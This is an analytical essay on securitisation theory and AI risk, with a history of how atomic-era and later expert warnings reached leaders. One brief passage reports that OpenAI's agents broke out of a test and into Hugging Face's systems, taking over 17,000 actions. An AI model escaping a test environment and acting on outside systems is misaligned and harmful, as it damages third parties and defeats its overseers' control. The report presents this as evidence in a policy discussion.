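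Rendall is less sure about AI. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect the danger to pass once developers learn to control it. Rendall doubts that developers will achieve control once and for all. They may manage it gradually and imperfectly, and a method that works for one generation of systems may fail for the next. In that case the danger would persist, as the nuclear danger has, and each extra precaution might always look worth taking.

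Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), of MGIMO University in Moscow, argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that sovereign states rest on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely. A warning that humanity may destroy itself contradicts that assumption, so a leader who fully accepted it would have to question the system of states, and with it the leader's own office. Leaders therefore tend to "eternalise" the threat, describing it as something humanity can live with for ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this habit in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in the climate negotiations from 1987 to 1992.

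The idea fits much official language, including the common phrase about "managing" nuclear risk. It is harder to test as an explanation, because a leader who gave up on atomic control out of distrust of Moscow would have sounded much the same. Uchaev and Kvartalnov also hold that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change for humanity's sake has succeeded, so their cases, too, are all failures. The ozone layer is a difficult case for the idea, because states agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying it without first having to rethink sovereignty. A defender might answer that replacing the gas in refrigerators never threatened the state system the way world control of atomic energy would have.

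The three explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If Sears is right, better relations between Washington and Beijing should make serious limits possible. If Rendall is right, better relations may come too late, after armies and companies already depend on the systems. Uchaev and Kvartalnov would expect leaders to keep describing AI as a permanent fact to be managed, however good relations became. The talks that began in 2026 are much too recent to show which explanation is right.

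### Whether to use security language at all

This theory began mostly as a warning. In the 1990s some scholars wanted to extend the word "security" to poverty, pollution and women's equality, hoping governments would take them more seriously. Wæver objected that the word brings us-and-them thinking with it. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, notes that people who use the theory tend to regard security as a failure of politics and prefer to take issues out of the security field.

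Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, apply that warning to Sears. They argue that the people speaking for humanity would probably be officials and experts from powerful states, a "global security elite" who might present their own interests as everyone's. Empires have done this before, and killed in the name of civilisation. Sears had worried about this himself. Belfield quotes him conceding in 2020 that his own work obscured differences between peoples to create a single "humanity".

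Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is close and direct, like an army on the border. A risk is a condition that could make harm possible later. There is no end to such conditions, so a government that treats every risk as urgently as a threat has no obvious place to stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" paper of 2019. Bostrom imagined a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and considered surveillance of the whole population as a remedy. He didn't recommend building such a surveillance system now, but his critics can fairly say that his reasoning leads to one.

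Another complaint concerns secrecy. In 1946 Congress created a category of atomic information that is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. *Technology, politics, and the secretization of nuclear knowledge* (2026) argues that such special rules came more from history than from what the technology required. Secret measures are also hard for an audience to withdraw. After the 2001 attacks, Bush authorised the warrantless interception of some Americans' international calls, and the public found out only in 2005.

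Critics usually propose ordinary risk management instead of exceptional measures, with licences, safety margins, inspections and reports. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for this approach to AI after examining 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They coded each passage by subject and counted how often codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarisation" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

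President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, while technical and scientific organisations more often described AI as a danger to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risk leads to more durable and cooperative policies than identifying enemies. Their counts show that certain words occur together, but can't show that the words caused the policies, since a department that already wants weapons will talk about adversaries anyway. Biden's order also did not prove durable despite its language of risk, since Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

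Defenders of security language reply that ordinary politics is too slow, whereas emergency powers can work within days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about eighteen months after the legislature passed it. AI companies release new models several times a year, so the rules will first apply to systems that hardly anyone had in mind when it passed.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons have put humanity in a state of emergency whether or not leaders say so. He cites a war game about Taiwan by two American research teams, in which 3 of the 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A game is poor evidence of how likely such a war is, but the players did reach that outcome without planning to. Still, the need for speed is an odd argument for exceptional measures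 against a danger that has lasted since 1945, because governments have had time to act through ordinary politics and have not done so.

Lewis-Jones has a better argument for the nuclear case. Nuclear deterrence is an exceptional measure that the public accepted long ago, and hardly any voters now find it strange that one person can order a nuclear launch. People who decline to use security language about humanity's survival leave the older claim for deterrence unopposed. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, he argues that a claim on behalf of humanity can succeed only by overwhelming the claim for deterrence. He also accepts that states will act on the claim for humanity only if they think it serves their own national security, which brings him closer to Sears's rival account than his language suggests.

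One compromise is to give exceptional measures an end date. Congress did this with sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of October 2001, which were due to expire after four years, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date at least forces a debate, though the people who hold the powers by then are well placed to win it.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

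In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that AI could match expert human researchers by about 2027 and far surpass people soon afterwards. He expected the American government to take over AI development in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and he thought it should.

All five elements of securitisation are present. Aschenbrenner speaks as an insider, and his audience is the American government and the people around it. The referent object is the United States, or sometimes the "free world", and the main threat is China. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The exceptional measure is the government project, with its secrecy and haste.

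A critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay found that it uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly describes a danger AI poses to humanity. The scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most is the theft of an advanced model's weights by China or another adversary.

The critic argues that Aschenbrenner's essay tells the national story, and that in Sears's cases states failed to reduce a common danger when that story prevailed. On this argument, once officials believe that survival depends on having the best AI, they will race even if no serious competitor exists, and they will see proposals for a pause or a joint international project as surrender. The critic concludes that Aschenbrenner makes the race more likely by persuading people that it is a fact.

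Much of this is convincing, but the theory can't settle whether Aschenbrenner is right about China, because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde deliberately set aside whether a threat is real. If a rival government would use advanced AI to dominate others, telling officials so is a warning as well as a performance. The rivalry also predates the essay. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, twenty months earlier. A congressional commission called for an AI Manhattan Project five months after the essay, but that timing doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner persuaded anybody.

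Word counts are also a rough measure, and Aschenbrenner does discuss the chance that AI will escape control. He argues that a comfortable American lead would give developers time to make their systems safe, and that the United States could later offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for restraint. His critic answers that governments which have securitised a race rarely slow down when they are ahead. The American atomic programme supports the critic, since the United States had a monopoly in 1946 and kept building bombs. But it is only one case, and the United States did offer international control while it was ahead.

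The two sides agree on more practical measures than their language suggests. Stronger protection for model weights makes sense to both, whether they fear Chinese theft or the spread of a dangerous system beyond anyone's control. Once the weights were safe, they would disagree about whether the president should use the lead over China to slow down or try to extend it.

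## How expert warnings reach heads of government, and what stops them

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warning online, where any official could read it. The physicists who first warned governments about the atomic bomb had to do so in private, and many were recent refugees with no friends in power. Historians can follow three of their attempts, made between 1939 and 1944, almost week by week. Two slowly led to the development of the bomb. In the third, Niels Bohr tried to get leaders to consider how to control it, and they responded by ordering enquiries into him.

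### Einstein and Szilard, 1939

American physicists learned in January 1939 that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. In March, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to brief it on the military possibilities. The Navy asked to be kept informed but did nothing more, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, published in 1945.

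Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. In July he and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Einstein didn't want to approach her, but he dictated a letter to the Belgian ambassador. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, who offered to take a letter to the White House. Szilard rewrote Einstein's draft for the president, dated it 2 August and got it to Sachs on the 15th.

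Sachs kept the Einstein-Szilard letter for eight weeks. War broke out in Europe, and he couldn't get an appointment. The Library of Congress (2020) notes that he also feared the president would overlook or misunderstand a letter that arrived without him. He wanted to read the material aloud because he thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Einstein-Szilard Letter*, 2017). Szilard grew impatient enough to consider finding another messenger.

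Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October and talked about nuclear power and medicine before turning to bombs. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost, and was persuaded only over breakfast the next day, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. He summed up Sachs's aim as "to see the Nazis don't blow us up". On 19 October he wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate.

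The board, known as the Uranium Committee, consisted of Lyman Briggs, who ran the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the army and the navy. It met two days later, and on 1 November it told the president that a bomb was possible and recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide and 4 tons of graphite for experiments. Briggs reported the first funding, $6,000, in February 1940.

Einstein sent another warning in March, and Roosevelt asked for a further meeting in a reply that is now among Szilard's papers. The committee met on 28 April. By then its members had heard that the Germans had set aside much of a research institute in Berlin for work on uranium. They still made no definite recommendation, because they were waiting for a measurement from Columbia. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects, worth about $300,000 in all. Smyth points out that a single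 radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

The wording of the warning may explain some of this caution. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) considered a bomb less certain than a new source of energy and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Spending a few thousand dollars on a measurement was a reasonable response to that. But Roosevelt had also passed the problem to three men with other jobs and no budget of their own, which left him little reason to ask about it again.

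### Frisch and Peierls, 1940

In early 1940, Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, what would happen if someone had a lump of pure uranium-235, the light form that makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. They calculated that roughly 600 grams would explode and gave the British government that figure. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much. Frisch and Peierls's figure was too low because they had overestimated how readily the nuclei split.

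Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, warned officials that a uranium bomb would match 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city. They said Germany could be working on one, since the theory was already in print, and named a Munich chemist whose whereabouts might give a clue. Because no shelter would help, they thought the best defence was to have a similar bomb. They asked the government to begin production as soon as possible, starting by separating a little uranium-235 to settle whether their estimate of the critical size was right. They admitted that the bomb would be harder to make if the true size was much larger.

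Frisch and Peierls gave their memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department. Oliphant sent it to Henry Tizard, who chaired a government committee on the science of air warfare, and Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to form a group to examine the memorandum. The group, later codenamed MAUD, first met on 10 April 1940. Officials wouldn't let the two men join because they were refugees from enemy countries, so Thomson took them on as consultants.

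The MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's friend and scientific adviser, passed the news to Winston Churchill. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) reproduces the minute Churchill wrote to his chiefs of staff on 30 August. In it he said he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but didn't want to stand in the way of improvement. The chiefs recommended immediate action with the highest priority.

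The British also sent their findings to Washington, where Briggs locked them in his safe. Oliphant discovered this when he visited in August 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he called Briggs an "inarticulate and unimpressive man" and took his case to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who helped get it to Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief. Bush's London office had already sent him a draft in July, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, which attributes the British report's influence to its concrete plans and its authors' reputation with Bush and Roosevelt.

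On 9 October 1941, almost two years after Sachs's visit, Bush briefed the president on the British findings, the likely cost, the time needed and the uncertainties. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and for how much, but to come back before starting production. Another American scientific review broadly confirmed the British conclusions in November. Roosevelt returned the review with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942, when the country was already at war.

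### Bohr, 1944

Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. In London he learned how far work on the bomb had advanced. He soon came to expect that the alliance with the Soviet Union would break down after the war and that an arms race would follow. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, while there was still enough trust to negotiate international control.

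Bohr had excellent contacts, but few would commit to supporting him. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, explains that Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, sympathised but thought it a bad moment to support him officially. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge close to Roosevelt, did raise the matter with the president, then asked Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wished to discuss it. Bohr returned to England with the message in April 1944.

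Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would keep him from making his case. Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Cherwell had done nothing to prepare Churchill for the meeting, that Cherwell and Churchill bickered, and that Bohr hardly spoke.

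Bohr tried again in writing, with *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). He spent several paragraphs admiring the American laboratories, referred to "an eventual competition" over the weapon, and left the judgement to statesmen. He did not mention the Soviet Union or ask Churchill to do anything in particular, and Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Roosevelt was friendlier. He talked with Bohr at length on 26 August, praised his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill. The two leaders met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park in September and initialled a short agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it, they turned down a suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the bomb, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bohr had proposed telling Stalin in confidence, not telling the world.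 Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Their suspicion came largely from Bohr's contacts. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite him to Moscow. Bohr showed the letter to the British secret service and drafted a polite refusal with its help, but the correspondence still counted against him. So did his talks with Frankfurter, who wasn't formally cleared to know about the bomb. Bohr used unofficial intermediaries because officials wouldn't speak for him, but doing so made him look like a security risk.

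Churchill understood what an atomic bomb was. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* shows that he had been writing popular articles about such weapons since 1927. It is harder to say whether he was wrong to turn Bohr down. Bohr predicted the arms race correctly, and Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, so there was less of a secret to protect than Churchill believed. But Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" of a good response.

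The Hyde Park agreement stayed so secret that after Roosevelt died in April 1945, his own officials had no authenticated copy. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one, according to a note accompanying *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. That June, a committee under Stimson came to accept part of Bohr's advice and agreed that the president should talk to Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference. Truman mentioned to Stalin there, in passing, that he had a powerful new weapon. The United States proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, after it had used two atomic bombs.

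### What the three warnings had in common, and what they didn't

| | Einstein and Szilard | Frisch and Peierls | Bohr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Uranium might make a very powerful bomb | About a pound of uranium-235 would make one | Without early talks with Moscow, the bomb will cause an arms race |
| Rival | Germany | Germany | None to beat; he wanted to confide in the Soviet Union |
| Messengers | Sachs, a friend of the president | Oliphant and Tizard, later Cherwell | Frankfurter, then Bohr himself |
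| Request | Support for experiments and a link to the physicists | A test, then production | An approach to Stalin |
| Time to a leader's decision | 10 weeks | About 17 months | About 7 months, then a refusal |

A warning could reach a leader quickly and still lead to little action. Sachs saw the president ten weeks after Einstein signed the letter, but the government spent very little for two years. The Birmingham memorandum took far longer to reach Churchill, but scientists who could judge it were at work within weeks because it gave them an estimate to check, the amount of uranium a bomb would need. The estimate was badly wrong, but it was more useful than a correct statement that a bomb was conceivable.

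Fear of a rival also mattered, although the German programme never came close to a bomb. Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail. Leaders can therefore act on a warning whose central fear is mistaken, so the fact that they acted isn't evidence that the warning was right.

A louder voice and a clearer letter would have helped Bohr, but he also made a different kind of request. The two warnings that succeeded offered a weapon to governments that were at war or expected to be, while Bohr asked two leaders to give up a secret advantage. Nathan Sears would say that leaders found the case for protecting the nation more persuasive than the case for protecting humanity, and that perhaps no messenger could have changed that. Szilard's later experience also suggests that the request mattered. In the summer of 1945 he organised a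 petition among the project's scientists against using the bomb on Japan, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. However, three cases from one war are too few to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the messenger.

### Why warnings fail

Political scientists call the distance between a warning and any action on it the warning-response gap. Most have blamed it on a lack of political will. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, a study of warnings to Western governments about wars and mass atrocities, think this puts too little responsibility on the people who give the warnings. They argue that a sign of trouble isn't yet a warning, and that the quality of a warning affects whether it persuades anyone even partly. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, distinguish between paying more attention, changing one's mind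 and mobilising to act. Bohr, for example, got Roosevelt's attention and apparently his sympathy, but didn't get him to act.

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy collected cases of experts whom officials ignored. They call them Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Big Think summarises their four factors as the warner's character, the decision-maker's response, the nature of the predicted event and the critics' behaviour. In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported by MIT News, Clarke said that a genuine Cassandra shows the data to other experts and challenges them to disprove it, which is roughly what Frisch and Peierls did.

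Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) found the book's cases better chosen than average, but said the book doesn't explain how they were selected. Researchers who begin with disasters that happened find the experts who predicted them but miss the equally confident experts who predicted disasters that never came. This weakness matters to any official who wants to use the book, because a president hears from both groups.

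Clarke's own experience is one of the best-documented cases of a crowded agenda. On 25 January 2001, five days into the Bush administration, he asked for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, but it didn't take place until 4 September, a week before the attacks. Meanwhile, two future hijackers were living in the United States, and no single agency was responsible for finding them. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one had a visa and the other had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't put them on a watch list until August 2001. The FBI was still looking for them on 11 September.

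Leaders also discount events that have never happened, a tendency Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome". In July 1990 Charles Allen, the CIA officer responsible for warning, estimated a better than 60% chance that Iraq would attack Kuwait. Arab leaders assured President George H. W. Bush that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Because no Arab government had seized another Arab state since the Second World War, their reassurance seemed more plausible than Allen's forecast until Iraq invaded on 2 August.

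An official who hears an alarming claim from one expert will ask which others agree. In 1940 the answer would have been misleading about the atomic bomb, because Bohr had been lecturing that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future. He still thought so in early 1943, when he declined an invitation to join the British work. American senators faced the same difficulty over AI at a closed forum in December 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, came to explain why he feared catastrophe. Hodan Omaar, from a think tank that has long been sceptical of such fears, also attended, with a statement published as *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023). Senators can't settle such a dispute by counting experts, and most have no other way to settle it.

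False alarms are expensive, and people remember them. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its forces on a costly alert because Egypt seemed about to attack. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, and no war came. In October, having been right in the spring, he gave the same assessment and maintained it until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Officials who act on a mistaken warning can also lose their jobs, as the head of the American agency that had urged mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 did the following year.

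Leaders who serve short terms have less reason to act on a danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year, because it will probably fall to a successor. Voters weaken the incentive further. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters, and found that voters rewarded the governing party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. A leader can thus believe a warning completely and still put off acting on it. In its encyclopedia of world problems, the Union of International Associations lists among the reasons for delay that some leaders take the warning very seriously and dread the choices it presents.

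Officials may reject a warning because they doubt the messenger, even when anyone could check the claim. From 2000, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, told American regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, pointing out that Madoff claimed to trade more options than existed in the market. In Altucher's *How to Discover the Secrets in Life*, Eddy says the regulators did not act because they found Markopolos obnoxious. An official inquiry later found that some also suspected his motives, because he worked for a competitor and hoped for a reward. The fund collapsed in December 2008.

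Clarke's *Cultivating Cassandras* proposes that a small team drawn from every cabinet agency look for neglected warnings, and that managers protect qualified dissenters. These changes would help when responsibility is divided or the messenger is unpopular. They would also send leaders more warnings, including more false ones, and nobody has counted how often governments overreact compared with how often they underreact.

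### Briefing legislators on AI

Campaigners worried about AI have mostly started with legislators, who are much easier to meet than prime ministers. The most active group in Britain is ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that in little more than a year the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians and persuaded more than 110 British lawmakers to join a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security. The report also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament.

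*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account by one of the group's policy advisers, reports that most of the British parliamentarians it briefed knew AI mainly as occasional users of chatbots, and that their small offices rarely had anyone with time to study it. Crowded agendas thus limit the attention of legislators as well as heads of government. A half-hour meeting may be most of what a legislator ever hears on the subject, which gives the campaigners an influence that their critics have reason to dislike.

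Staff do much of the listening in Washington. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 and found most people willing to listen, according to an interview he later published. *Cheat Sheet*, a card for volunteers who lobby American legislators, recommends trying out new arguments on staff because they are candid about what works. It mostly suggests quoting facts about who is worried: the share of Americans who want rules for AI (97% in one poll), the number of scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and an AI company chief's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. Campaigners evidently believe that authority and public opinion persuade legislators more than technical detail does. They have nothing quite like the technical claim physicists had in 1940, which other physicists could test within months.

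All these accounts come from people describing their own work, and they have a reason to impress the donors who read their impact reports. Legislators who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who decline. Joining a coalition commits a lawmaker to very little, and 110 lawmakers are a small share of the British Parliament, which has more than 1,400 members across its two houses. The numbers are good evidence that the meetings happened and that many lawmakers will sign a strong statement, but much weaker evidence of how they would vote on a costly law.

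Legislators who think about AI may not be thinking about extinction. Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a discussion by a House subcommittee that April. One member feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked whether to outlaw AI-made pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. The conversation also turned to the destruction of humanity, but each member had a different concern, and a campaigner who wants one specific law has to compete with all the other concerns.

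The expert advice behind Andy Burnham's warning of November 2026 reached him more directly. It came in a letter from the AI Security Institute, which is part of his own government, so he could cite it without having to vouch for an outsider, much as Churchill could rely on Cherwell. Campaigners may have made parliament more receptive to Burnham's warning, but there is no evidence yet that they prompted it.

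### When the companies raise the alarm

AI companies have better access to heads of government than any campaigner, and their leaders now give some of the gravest warnings. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He promised independent auditors the same access to his company's systems as its own employees, on a permanent basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, according to Common Dreams (2026), and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

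President Trump spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was pleased about it. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Both remarks come from the Associated Press, and are quoted in a Common Dreams article that attacks them. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies get the rules that suit them. A large developer can afford lawyers, audits and safety teams whose cost would ruin a small one, so strict rules may protect it from competition.

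Other officials have treated such warnings as credible because people seldom say things that damage their own interests unless they are true. When Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his industry in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them, and called the hearing historic. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement on extinction to the European Parliament and stressed that leading AI developers were among those behind it. Both spoke when the companies were asking for rules in general terms and before the White House had made its opposition so plain.

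One way to judge between these readings is to ask how much a proposal could hurt the company making it. Anthropic offered auditors permanent access without waiting for its rivals, even though the auditors may find something embarrassing. A slowdown by the whole industry would hurt a leading company much less, and might preserve its lead. But a frightened company would also ask for everyone to slow down, because if it stopped alone, its customers would go to competitors. A call for an industry-wide slowdown is therefore consistent with both fear and self-interest, and a chief executive may well have both motives.

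Officials can learn more by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word. In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no reason to exaggerate the abilities of OpenAI's technology, counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

Szilard also stood to gain from his warning. He wanted the government to fund uranium experiments, and the first substantial contract, for $40,000 in November 1940, went to Columbia University, where he and Fermi were doing them. An official would still have been wrong to dismiss the letter in 1939 because of that interest.

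## How disasters, films and exercises moved leaders to act

Leaders often take up a problem only after a disaster, even when experts have warned them about it for years. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how American officials come to work on some problems and not others. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal a possible future harm, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). COVID-19 fits this definition poorly, because experts had expected a pandemic and the disease spread over months.

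Kingdon thought that an alarming event changes policy only if officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable policy ready, and the political situation favours action. He called these "streams" because each develops largely on its own. For example, specialists may refine a proposal for a decade before any politician wants it. When all three come together, a "window of opportunity" opens and people who have been promoting the proposal can push it through, though most windows close without any action. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the policy usually has to exist beforehand because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch.

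In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and within 17 months Congress had ended a long deadlock and passed a new law on oil spills. American school shootings attract at least as much attention, and legislators have plenty of bills ready, but the shootings seldom lead to new laws because the two sides remain so divided.

Kingdon based his model on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, but an international agreement needs favourable politics in several capitals at once. His claim is also easy to confirm after the fact, because some proposal usually already existed. A fairer test is whether governments agreed sooner when the proposal was more complete at the time of the event.

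### Castle Bravo, Cuba and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. A month after the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on nuclear testing.

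The treaty that banned most nuclear tests came nine years and five months after Castle Bravo. In 1954 no government had a draft. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, considered a moratorium that spring but had dropped the idea by the end of June. They got most of their technical advice from the Atomic Energy Commission and its weapons laboratories, which wanted to continue testing. Political scientists call such control over an issue a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) presents the concept as a way to explain why policies so often stay the same, which Kingdon's model explains poorly. The monopoly on testing weakened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, because Eisenhower then brought new science advisers into the White House who thought that a ban could be monitored.

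Talks on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva in October 1958. They stalled over underground tests, which instruments of the time couldn't reliably distinguish from small earthquakes. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. In August 1962 the American and British delegations offered two draft treaties, one that banned all tests and one that needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests.

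Two months later Kennedy discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war, partly because they had trouble communicating. A letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Kennedy on 26 October. Two days later, to save time, Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles.

On 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, soon known as the hotline. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for such a link since 1960, and an American disarmament plan of April 1962 had proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. The link was cheap and did not require either side to give up any weapons.

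The test ban followed on 5 August. Talks on a full ban had failed again over the winter, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven. In July Khrushchev accepted a limited ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in eleven days, working largely from the Western draft of 1962.

The missile crisis was one of several causes of the test ban treaty. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had reason to improve relations with the West, and American parents had worried for years about radioactive strontium in milk. But the crisis gave both leaders a strong personal motive to reach some agreement, and the limited draft was one they could sign quickly because it left out the hardest problem, underground testing. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than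 before it.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities disclosed the accident nearly three days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. One required governments to report accidents likely to affect other countries. The other set out how a country could ask for help after an accident, and on what terms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), 50 countries signed immediately.

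Much of the negotiators' material predated the accident. The IAEA's collection of documents on the negotiations includes earlier guidelines on both subjects. The Soviet Union had helped draft the guidelines on reporting but failed to follow them. Those guidelines became the basis of the new convention. When a reporter asked what difference the convention would have made in April, Hans Blix, the head of the agency, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

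The notification convention required a government to report only a release likely to cross a border and to matter for safety in another country, which left it some room for judgement. The Netherlands wanted governments to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference put that off. The convention didn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised separately to report any that might affect a neighbour. Governments didn't adopt binding safety standards for reactors, which the agency had also promised to consider, until 1994.

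| Event | What already existed | Agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Calls for restraint, but no draft | Limited test ban, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A published proposal | Hotline, June 1963 | Just under 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A draft treaty | Limited test ban, August 1963 | 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Guidelines on reporting and assistance | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |

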